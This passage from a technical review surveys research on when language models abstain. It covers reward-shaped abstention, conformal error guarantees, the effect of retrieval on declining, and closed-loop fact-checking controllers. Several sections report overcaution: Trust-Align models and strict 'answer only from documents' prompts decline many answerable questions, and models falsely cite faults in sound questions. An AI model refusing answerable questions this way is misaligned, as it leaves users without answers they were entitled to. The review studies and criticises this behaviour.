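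The researchers therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards. At the same answer rate, this method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is narrow, but a developer can also change the threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's answer rate hardly moved even when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

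### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, where the answer rates of two small models were very sensitive to the reward for "I don't know". The models were given multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point, an error earned −1, and "I don't know" earned r, which the researchers varied. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

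| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: answer rate and precision | Qwen-3-4B: answer rate and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 93%, 48% | 93%, 71% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 100%, 49% | 100%, 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 93%, 50% | 93%, 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 21%, 71% | 83%, 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, none | 58%, 82% |

The answering rule explains much of this pattern. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. When declining earns a reward of −0.5, it never beats guessing, and neither model declined at that reward.

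Granite got 46.8% of the questions right before training, so it would average about −0.06 points if it answered every question. Always declining earns more than that once the reward for declining reaches 0. When the reward was 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, although it would have scored higher by answering the questions it was most likely to get right. Qwen got 67.5% right before training, so it would average 0.35 points by answering every question, slightly more than the 0.3 it would get by always declining, which may be why it kept answering.

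For Qwen, only the highest reward gave better precision than the untrained model with an "I don't know" option, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 65% to 48%. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the test set had only about 100 questions.

Rewards can also fail because a model almost never produces the behaviour they are meant to encourage. On open-ended mathematics problems, untrained Granite declined 0.03% of the time, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it still answered everything, but its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then taught another copy to abstain by labelling a random 30% of its training examples "I don't know" before the reward stage. That copy answered 61% of the problems, and 57% of its answers were correct. The copy that never learned to abstain was therefore more reliable,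 even though it attempted every problem, which fits the findings of Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

Training with a fixed reward also gives the model a fixed tolerance for risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to avoid this by training models to follow a confidence target in the prompt, so that a user could ask for only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. It cites an earlier attempt that failed to produce different behaviour for different targets.

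### Statistical guarantees

A threshold may have worked on past questions by luck. Conformal methods use questions with known answers, called calibration data, to give guarantees about future ones. The classic version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A chatbot usually has to give one answer or none, so its developer needs a limit on the error rate among the answers it gives.

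Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a related method for this purpose. The developer picks a maximum error rate and a list of K candidate thresholds, then runs the model on the calibration questions. For each threshold, the method counts the n answers that would pass and the share of them that are wrong. It then adds a safety margin, which in the simpler of their two versions is

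√( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The method chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the error rate plus the margin within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds with δ = 0.05. If 1,000 answers pass one of them and 50 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the margin is 5.5 points. The developer can then promise an error rate of at most 10.5%. If only 100 answers pass and 5 are wrong, the limit rises to about 22%. A low guaranteed error rate therefore requires a lot of calibration data.

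The guarantee also requires the calibration questions to be exchangeable with future ones, which in practice means that both come from the same mix of users and topics. A company that calibrates its chatbot in spring and launches a new product in summer loses the guarantee when customers start asking about that product. The model and its settings must also stay the same, and the calibration answers must be graded correctly. Even then, the limit applies to the average over all the answers the system gives, so the error rate for a rare topic could be much higher.

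Dong and Shinnou's proof also requires the developer to choose the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results, but their step-by-step algorithm takes the thresholds from the calibration scores and leaves K out of the margin. A developer who copied the algorithm as printed would not get the proven guarantee.

### When "unknown" is one of the options

All these methods treat an abstention as a sign of uncertainty. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, show that the prompt can also cause a model to abstain. In a revised version of the paper, they test DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic questions that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. With "Unknown" as an added option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

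Replacing the extra option "Unknown" with a random word had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had declined, the models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had declined, the models gave a fault in the question as the reason at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had a definite answer.

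The effect was small on ordinary four-option questions. Tests on open models suggest that it arises mainly when developers train a model to follow instructions, and it was weaker in larger models. The choice to decline also wasn't random. In about two thirds of cases, a model that had declined a question declined it again in all three repeats.

Ling and colleagues conclude that models may be imitating the look of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. Their strongest evidence is that in 40.6% of the cases where a model declined to answer, a separate classifier judged that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer. The classifier makes many mistakes, although the researchers also checked 300 samples by hand.

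The 66% result is weaker evidence. Models that knew only about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 66%. Picking "Cerulean" could also be a sign of real doubt if a model has no better way to express it.

The "unknown" option also made the remaining answers more reliable. Without it, the models answered every question with a precision of about 79%. With it, they answered about 65% of the questions with a precision of about 91%, and wrong answers fell from roughly 21% of all questions to 6%. Under right-or-wrong grading, the score would fall by almost 20 points. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the average score would rise from about 0.18 to 0.41. A developer who adds this option may get more reliable answers, but can't take each "unknown" as proof that the model didn't know.

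## How retrieval changes a model's willingness to decline

Adding search to a model changes how often it declines to answer, but studies disagree on whether it declines more or less often. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that models declined fewer unanswerable questions when they could search. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that one round of retrieval made nearly every model decline more of them, and that further rounds reversed part of that increase.

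### Searching for answers that don't exist

Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions are similar in topic and length. The researchers gave nine models every question, with and without a Wikipedia search tool that the models could call up to ten times.

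| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – Missing detail | 27.7% | 22.0% |

The two overall changes reported in the paper, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3 and correct abstention fell by 7.0.

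One small model accounts for most of the fall. Hermes3-3B declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, declined slightly more often when it could search. (The paper's figures for the nine models average 53.6% without search, not 54.7%.)

Kimi-K2 still made some mistakes. For example, when it was asked for the coordinates of Atlantis without search, it replied that there are none because nobody has shown that Atlantis existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania.

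Xie and colleagues suggest that such mistakes happen because documents mostly record what people know, not what they don't. They had GPT-4o-mini label each retrieved document by whether it gave a reason not to answer, such as a statement that the answer is unknown. The six models in this test declined 89–99% of the unanswerable questions when every document gave such a reason, but only 16–20% when none did. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave a reason not to answer.

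This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the models to decline, because the two groups contain different questions. A search about a famous myth is likely to return a page debunking it, but a model may recognise the question as flawed without that page. Xie and colleagues also tried adding, for each question, ten artificial documents explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool rarely ranked those documents highly enough to return them.

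### The cost of a correct response

Xie and colleagues use "over-searching" for searches that cost more without making the response better. They measure cost in tokens per correct response:

total cost of all questions ÷ number of correct responses

where the cost of one question is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

The weights reflect typical prices. A correct response is either a right answer or a justified abstention. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice, the question costs 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. If half of its responses to such questions are correct, each correct response costs 3,400 on average.

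Search doubled the average cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. In a separate test, the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini its own search tool and raised the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, and the cost per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120.

The measure shows when further searching is no longer worthwhile. But like the accuracy scores that reward guessing, it counts a wrong answer and an unnecessary "I don't know" the same way.

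### Facts newer than the documents

Thakur and colleagues at Purdue University used a wiki about the video game Minecraft to write questions with real answers that neither the model nor its documents should contain. The models could search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The answers to 300 questions came from pages created later, and another 700 questions had answers in the older pages.

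One question is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. A model gets credit only if it answers that it doesn't know. Qwen3 32B answered that the item doesn't exist and "would provide 0 armor points", a premise denial that counts as a failure. Llama 3.3 70B, answering from memory, gave a made-up value of 8.

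The study tested 27 models in 40 configurations, since some models were run both with and without reasoning. In the single-round version, the system always retrieved five passages before the model answered. In the iterative version, the model read those passages and judged whether they were sufficient. If they weren't, it wrote follow-up questions and the system retrieved more passages, up to twice.

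| Average of 40 configurations | No retrieval | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply become more cautious. Further rounds of retrieval lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while average accuracy barely changed.

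For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the model's cut-off. Without retrieval, it invented three types of Sulfur Cube. With one round of retrieval, it declined to answer. After further rounds, it found the page for the Magma Cube, stated that the two creatures were the same and answered from that page.

The iterative version also gave the model more text, so the model's judgement of its own context may not be the main cause of the lower correct abstention. For 11 of the models, correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages retrieved at once, and 44.9% with the iterative version. The instructions for judging the context may also have contributed, since they covered whether the model needed more information but not whether it should decline.

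More sophisticated retrieval had a similar effect. When the researchers rewrote the search queries and re-sorted the results by relevance, average correct abstention across 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. All 12 models moved in the same direction, but few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

The effect of reasoning also depends on retrieval. Across 13 models, turning on reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points without retrieval, but by only 0.9 points with one round of retrieval. The 0.9-point figure combines an average gain of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models with an average loss of the same size for the other seven.

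### Whether the retrieved text is enough

In the iterative version, a model had to judge whether its passages were enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google study of this kind of judgement, defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

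An attribution check needs an answer to compare with the source, but a sufficiency check needs only the question and the text, so a system can run it before the model writes anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient in 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. Neither check establishes whether the text itself is correct.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o hardly changed, falling from 34.4% to 31.2%. These questions all had answers, so correct answers probably replaced some of the abstentions. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

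Declining whenever the context is insufficient would throw away many correct answers. Leading models at the time answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training or because the text supplied a missing piece.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence in its answer. They trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the two signals, then withheld answers that fell below a threshold. At a given answer rate, this raised precision over confidence alone by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. The gain was largest for Gemma 27B on one set of questions, but the sufficiency verdict added nothing on another set, where Gemma 27B got only 18.4% right.

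### Passages that support a wrong answer

A sufficiency check offers no protection when a retrieved passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on the same questions with different passages. In one case, he took a passage that identified the singer of a song as Tami Lynn, changed her name to Anne Archer, and placed the altered passage among four others that didn't contain the answer.

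The models were told to answer only from the passages and to abstain if there wasn't enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When a passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, with a range of 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model, the questions and the version of the prompt. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first made little difference.

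Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. This standard is harsh because the prompt told the models to rely on the passages, and the altered passage contained enough information to answer the question. No other passage contradicted it, so a model could detect the error only from memory.

Setiawan also tried using the model's memory as a check. The system asked the model the question again without any passages, and abstained if the model confidently gave a different answer. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, since a model's memory is often wrong when the passage is right. Using a separate classifier to compare the passages with the remembered answer kept more of the correct answers, but this failed when the model remembered the same falsehood as the passage.

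### Declining questions that have answers

Training a model to abstain can make it decline too often once it has documents. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain, along with the Qwen2.5 models they were based on, all with one round of retrieval.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
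| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Both Trust-Align models lost more than half of their accuracy, almost entirely because they declined so often. When they answered, they were about as accurate as the original models. Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the answerable questions, and the original model had scored 43.2% on those same questions. Its developers had trained it to answer only from the documents, but this test also accepted answers from memory.

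Abstain-R1 lost much less accuracy, but most of its gain in abstention may have come from its prompt. When the researchers gave the original model the same prompt, its correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, and it attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. Without this special training, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% correct abstention and attempted slightly more of the answerable questions (78.7%). Gemini was still sometimes too cautious. For example, it declined to say which creature would scare off a cave spider although, according to its top passage, cave spiders "are scared of armadillos".

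An instruction to answer only from the documents also produced many unnecessary refusals. Nine configurations, tested on a sample of the questions with one retrieved passage per question, declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt also let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones. Only 46% of the answerable questions were paired with the passage they came from, so a model that followed the stricter instruction had to decline many questions it could have answered from memory.

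### Why the results differ

Xie and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues both report "abstention" before and after retrieval, but their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Xie and colleagues | Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | Unknown answers, false premises, missing details | Real facts newer than the documents |
| Retrieval | The model chooses whether to search | The system always supplies passages |
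| Instruction to decline | Only in a separate test | In every prompt |
| Reply that rejects the premise | Counts as abstention | Counts as a failure |
| Correct abstention without retrieval | 54.7% | 17.1% |
| Correct abstention with retrieval | 47.7% | 56.4% (one round) |

Scoring explains most of the difference between the two studies' abstention rates without retrieval. If premise denials counted as abstentions, Thakur and colleagues' models would have declined 49.5% of the unanswerable questions, close to the 54.7% in the other study. One round of retrieval would still have raised that rate to 70.2%, so scoring can't explain why the two studies found opposite effects of retrieval.

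The type of question probably matters more. A model can often tell from the wording that nobody knows who won a future World Cup, and a search can only add text that looks like an answer. The wording of the copper armour question doesn't show that the answer is missing, so a page listing the four older kinds of armour helps the model notice the gap.

The prompt may matter as much as retrieval. When Xie and colleagues told six models with search that a question might be unanswerable, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Search had lowered correct abstention by only about two points in the same models. Thakur and colleagues also changed their prompts when they added retrieval. Without documents, the prompt required the reply "I do not know the answer", but with documents it allowed a reply that the provided context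 didn't contain the answer. Models may produce the second reply more readily, which would account for some of the increase in abstention.

Joren and colleagues measured abstention on questions that had answers, so their results don't settle how retrieval changes a model's willingness to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, so retrieval could only lower its abstention rate.

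The studies report conflicting results for the first round of retrieval but similar results for further searching. Correct abstention fell when o4-mini could search more and when Thakur and colleagues' models could request more passages. Citation accuracy also fell in Onweller and colleagues' test as the limit on tool calls rose. A direct test of the conflicting results would use both sets of questions with the same prompt, scoring and number of passages.

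### Tuning search and abstention together

Thakur and colleagues' iterative search system was 0.8 percentage points more accurate on answerable questions than a single round of search, but its rate of correct abstention was 10 points lower. Which system is better for a developer therefore depends on how many of the users' questions are unanswerable.

If 5% of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the extra rounds gain about 8 correct answers and lose 5 correct abstentions. If 30% are unanswerable, they gain about 6 correct answers and lose 30 correct abstentions. If a correct answer and a correct abstention are equally valuable, the gains and losses balance when about 7% of the questions are unanswerable. That percentage is lower if wrong answers do extra harm. These figures are averages from one video game wiki, so a developer would need to measure both effects on real questions.

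Tuning abstention first doesn't avoid the problem. A confidence threshold that works for a model answering from memory may let through too many errors once retrieved passages make wrong answers look plausible. It may also withhold good answers that the passages support. A developer therefore has to retest the threshold after changing the number of passages, the search tool or the prompt. The statistical guarantees described earlier would also need new calibration data.

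This is the main argument for treating the components as one system, but it doesn't show that the result of one check should decide the next step, since a developer could tune search and abstention together and then leave the settings fixed. In the iterative version, a verdict on the context did decide whether to search again, and that version handled unanswerable questions worse than a single round of search. The verdict couldn't make the model decline, and nothing checked the finished answer.

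The evidence also leaves out most of the strongest current models. Joren and colleagues used models from 2024, Setiawan's were small, and the other two studies relied mainly on open models and cheaper commercial ones.

None of the four studies tested execution checks. A failed program might make a model more likely to decline to answer. A successful one might make it less likely to decline, even if the program used the wrong inputs. In the revenue example, a correct calculation of 25% growth could make a model more confident in the unsupported claim that most of the growth came from overseas.

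## What makes separate checks a single control loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the effect of each action feeds into the next decision. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour whatever the temperature. A chatbot with a search tool, a code sandbox and training to abstain when it doesn't know the answer can still be open-loop, if the result of one never affects the use of the others.

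Researchers use the term "control loop" for very different things, so anyone who wants to know whether a product's checks form one has to define it first. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human ratings as a loop, with the ratings as the feedback and the training algorithm as the controller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls every agent a closed-loop system. (An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result.) Others use the term for software that edits a text until it reaches a target reading level.

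### Five criteria

Published designs contain five features that together distinguish a control loop for factual claims from a collection of separate checks:

- One record holds all the claims and verdicts, and every component reads it.
- A verdict changes what the system does next.
- One set of prices covers errors, abstentions and effort, such as searches and program runs.
- A stopping rule ends the process.
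- The system withholds a claim that the checks fail to support.

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes the reading-level software. A model writes a passage, and ordinary code scores its difficulty with four standard formulas. If the average is outside the target range, the model changes some words or sentences. The code accepts the edit only if it brings the score closer to the target and keeps enough of the original content. The loop stops when the passage reaches the range or after five rounds, and an archive stores every version with its scores. The loop hit the target in 92.5–98.8% of cases, compared with 21.1–31.6% for a single prompt.

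The comparison is uneven because the single prompts produced new passages while the loop adapted existing ones. The loop also optimised the same formulas that defined success, so the result doesn't show that readers found the passages easier. Nothing in the loop checks facts either. Its content score is weighted 45% on preserved names, 35% on numbers and 20% on keywords, and the lower of its two pass marks is 0.72. A passage that kept every name and keyword could lose 80% of its numbers and still reach that mark.

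Zhou and colleagues' loop has no rewards or penalties, but *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) specifies them for a controller that decides whether a coding agent should reuse a stored fix for an error message. Similar-looking errors can have different causes, so a close match counts as evidence but isn't enough to justify reusing the fix. The controller gains 2 points for a verified fix and 0.5 for a correct abstention, and loses 4 for using a wrong fix. It also incurs small penalties for time and tokens. Iscan chose these values himself and tested the controller only on replayed cases.

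*Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks into one estimate of the probability that a response is reliable. The checks include pass-or-fail results, such as unit tests, and softer signals, such as support from retrieved documents. The controller then either returns the response or calls a stronger, more expensive model. It cannot abstain, so if neither model can answer correctly, the user may get a wrong answer at a higher cost.

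*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for long problems, describes a controller that can accept an answer, verify it, try alternatives, go back a step or abstain. The controller picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Cai and colleagues call this closed loop a "design ideal" and observe that existing methods usually supply only parts of it.

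The record and the stopping rule also have precedents in systems that use tools. The controller in *AgentLoop* (2026) receives the checker's output, the history of tool calls, and limits on time and rounds. Labels such as "tool conflict" and "low confidence" help it decide whether to run another round of tools or give a final answer. *VReAct* (2026) limits how often rejected work can go back for revision. It also counts abstentions separately from "silent errors", which are wrong answers that later steps can't distinguish from right ones.

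### Reversing one verdict

A developer can test whether a verdict affects the system's behaviour by changing it from "supported" to "contradicted" in a saved run, leaving everything else as it was, and restarting the system from that point. The verdict affects behaviour if the system then searches again, runs a program, rewrites the answer or withholds a claim, and is only a label if nothing changes.

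*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies the same logic to questions an assistant might ask its user. If the reply can't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions, asking the question gains nothing. A check whose verdict changes nothing in the system can still be useful as a warning to the user, but then the user has to act on it.

The test needs a comparison run, because models can behave differently on identical input. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fact-checking model gave different verdicts on 20 of 293 requests when each was sent twice, with settings that should have removed randomness. A developer should therefore restart the system several times with the original verdict and several times with the reversed one.

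Each kind of check needs its own test, since a system may respond when a program fails but ignore an unsupported citation. Passing shows only that the verdicts affect what the system does, so a system that reacts to wrong verdicts will also pass.

### Borderline systems

The table applies the five criteria to systems that people might reasonably call control loops.

| System | Shared record | Verdict changes the next step | Common prices | Stopping rule | Withholds unsupported claims |
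|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, code tool and trained caution, all separate | No | No | No | None for checks | Only if the model happens to decline |
| Filter that blocks low-scoring answers | No | Only shows or blocks the answer | No | Ends after one check | Blocks the whole answer |
| Filter that returns its reason for a rewrite | Partly | Yes | Usually not | If the developer sets one | If the developer adds it |
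| Agent that searches and judges itself | Only in the model's own text | Yes | Usually not | Usually a limit on steps | If the model chooses to |
| COMPASS | No | Yes, for the next token | No | Ends with the text | No |

An assistant with separate features may still react to some results. For example, the model can fix its code after an error message from the sandbox. But if nothing compares the draft's claims with the sources or the program's output, the assistant has no verdict on those claims to reverse.

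A blocking filter, such as Amazon Bedrock's grounding check when it replaces a response with a fixed message, minimally passes the reversal test because its result determines whether the user sees the answer or the message. But it isn't a loop, because each answer goes through the filter only once. It also discards any correct claims in a blocked answer.

If the filter returns its reason for rejecting an answer, the model can rewrite the answer and the filter can check the new version. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews research on guardrails, which are programs that screen what a model does, and reports that designs with this kind of feedback outperform those that only allow or block. To meet the other criteria, the developer has to limit the number of rewrites, withhold any answer that still fails, and set the penalties the system needs to work out whether another search is worthwhile.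 The developer also has to monitor the rewrites, because a model may satisfy the filter by becoming vague. For example, "Overseas markets played a part" is easier to get past a checker than "mostly overseas", but it is less useful.

An agent that judges its own work is harder to classify. Its verdicts change its behaviour, but the model that made the mistake also has to detect it. Cai and colleagues collected results from studies that compared self-correction with feedback from outside the model.

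| Task and model | Before correction | After self-correction | With outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Stacking blocks, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% |

The models are old, and some of the outside feedback came from an oracle, a source that already has the right answer, which no deployed check could match. Still, self-correction made three of the four results worse. A search tool doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same model judges whether the page it found supports its claim. That makes the model an unreliable sensor in the control loop. Moving this judgment to a separate checker, or to a program if one can test the claim, would improve the sensor without changing the rest of the loop.

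### COMPASS and feedback inside the model

*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard engineering controller inside the model. At every token, the system measures how much attention the model's attention heads give to the documents in the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A classifier uses recent measurements to estimate the risk that the model is writing something the documents don't support. If the risk is above a target, the controller increases the weight of the documents for the next token.

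The controller is a PID controller, named after its three terms. The proportional term responds to the current gap between the risk and its target, the integral term to the gaps accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how fast the risk is changing. COMPASS weights these terms at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the derivative term has no effect. If the target is 0.5 and the risk rises to 0.7, the gap is 0.2, so the proportional term contributes 0.16 and the integral term grows by 0.04 for every token that the risk stays there. Other settings limit how strong the adjustment can get and how quickly.

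Sahay and colleagues report that COMPASS lowered the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the hallucinations and agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 samples. Its 7% error rate is larger than the reported reduction, although some of the errors should affect both sides of the comparison equally. The results table also doesn't separate the PID rule's contribution from that of a simple threshold on the risk score.

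COMPASS is a control loop in the engineering sense, but it controls only the model's attention. It doesn't test whether a document supports a sentence, and it can't decline to answer. For the overseas question, it could make the model attend more closely to annual reports that don't contain the answer.

### Whether to search, answer or abstain

An example shows the benefit of scoring searches and answers on the same scale. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and an abstention scores 0. Under the answering rule, the system should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. It is 70% confident in its draft answer. A search deducts 0.05 points and will either raise its confidence to 95% or lower it to 45%, with equal chance.

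| Choice | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.70 − 3 × 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Abstain at once | – | 0 |
| Search, then answer whatever the result | −0.20 − 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Search, then answer at 95% or abstain at 45% | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.05 | 0.35 |

The search is worthwhile only because the system can use the result to decide whether to answer. On average, the search leaves confidence at 70%, so a system that always answers would just lose 0.05 points by searching. A system that can abstain would also lose 0.05 points if the two possible results were 74% and 66%, because it would abstain after either one.

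Setting each component's trade-offs separately can lead to the wrong choice even when each component follows its own rule correctly. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a system that can answer directly or search first, with no option to abstain. It should search only if the expected accuracy after searching, discounted for the delay, is at least the accuracy of answering directly. In the example, expected accuracy is 70% either way, so the system would skip the search under that rule. A separate abstention component with a 75% threshold would then withhold the answer. The system would score 0 and miss the 0.35 points available from using search and abstention together.

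None of this requires a loop, however, because a fixed sequence that always searches once and then decides whether to answer also scores 0.35. A loop helps when confidence varies between questions. At 99% confidence, answering immediately scores 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96, while searching first can score at most 0.95, even if the search removes all doubt. A controller that chooses its next step based on its confidence would skip the search.

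That saves very little, because if the system makes good use of what it finds, skipping a search can never gain more than the 0.05 points deducted for it. So a developer whose searches are cheap may lose almost nothing by using the fixed sequence. The case for a controller is stronger when checks are expensive or can do harm. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that searching made models somewhat less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

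A controller also has to predict how useful a search will be. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) compared rules for deciding when to search at a given price per token. Estimating the gain for each question added 2.48 points over the best rule that treated every question alike. Estimating the cost for each question added 0.68 points, which could be chance, and using both estimates added 2.49. The gain estimates came from labelled trial runs, which a deployed system wouldn't have and whose cost was left out of the benchmark.

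In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. Their method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across four kinds of task.

### The revenue example from draft to answer

A loop that meets all five criteria could handle the company question as follows. The user asks how much revenue grew from 2023 to 2025 and what share of the growth came from overseas. The draft answer is "20%, mostly overseas". The system splits the draft into claims and adds the two revenue figures that the percentage depends on.

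| Claim in the record | Check | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was 80 million in 2023 | Attribution | Supported | Use in the calculation |
| Revenue was 100 million in 2025 | Attribution | Supported | Use in the calculation |
| Revenue grew 20% | Execution: (100 − 80) / 80 = 25% | Contradicted | Replace with 25% and check again |
| Most of the growth came from overseas | Attribution | Not enough information | Consider a search |

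The order of the checks matters because if the attribution check had contradicted a revenue figure, the system would have reread the report before running the program. The developer, not the model, supplies the growth formula.

The corrected claim now goes back for another check. A strict attribution checker might reject "25%" because it doesn't appear in the reports. The controller keeps the claim because the shared record shows that the reports support both inputs and that the program produces 25% from them. Without that record, the controller could remove a correct figure from the answer.

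For the overseas claim, the controller uses the point values from the previous example. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of finding a regional breakdown, which would let the system answer with 95% confidence. The search is worth 0.20 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.11 points, so the system searches. It finds only an article about the company's new office in Singapore, which doesn't change the verdict. The controller then lowers its estimated chance of finding a breakdown to 5%. Another search would be worth 0.05 × 0.80 − 0.05 = −0.01 points, so the stopping rule applies and the system withholds the claim.

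The final answer is "Revenue grew 25%, from 80 million in 2023 to 100 million in 2025. The reports don't show how much of the growth came from overseas." The second sentence is also a claim, but about the reports, and the system can check it by searching them for regional figures. The system must not turn it into "The company has no overseas sales", which would be a premise denial.

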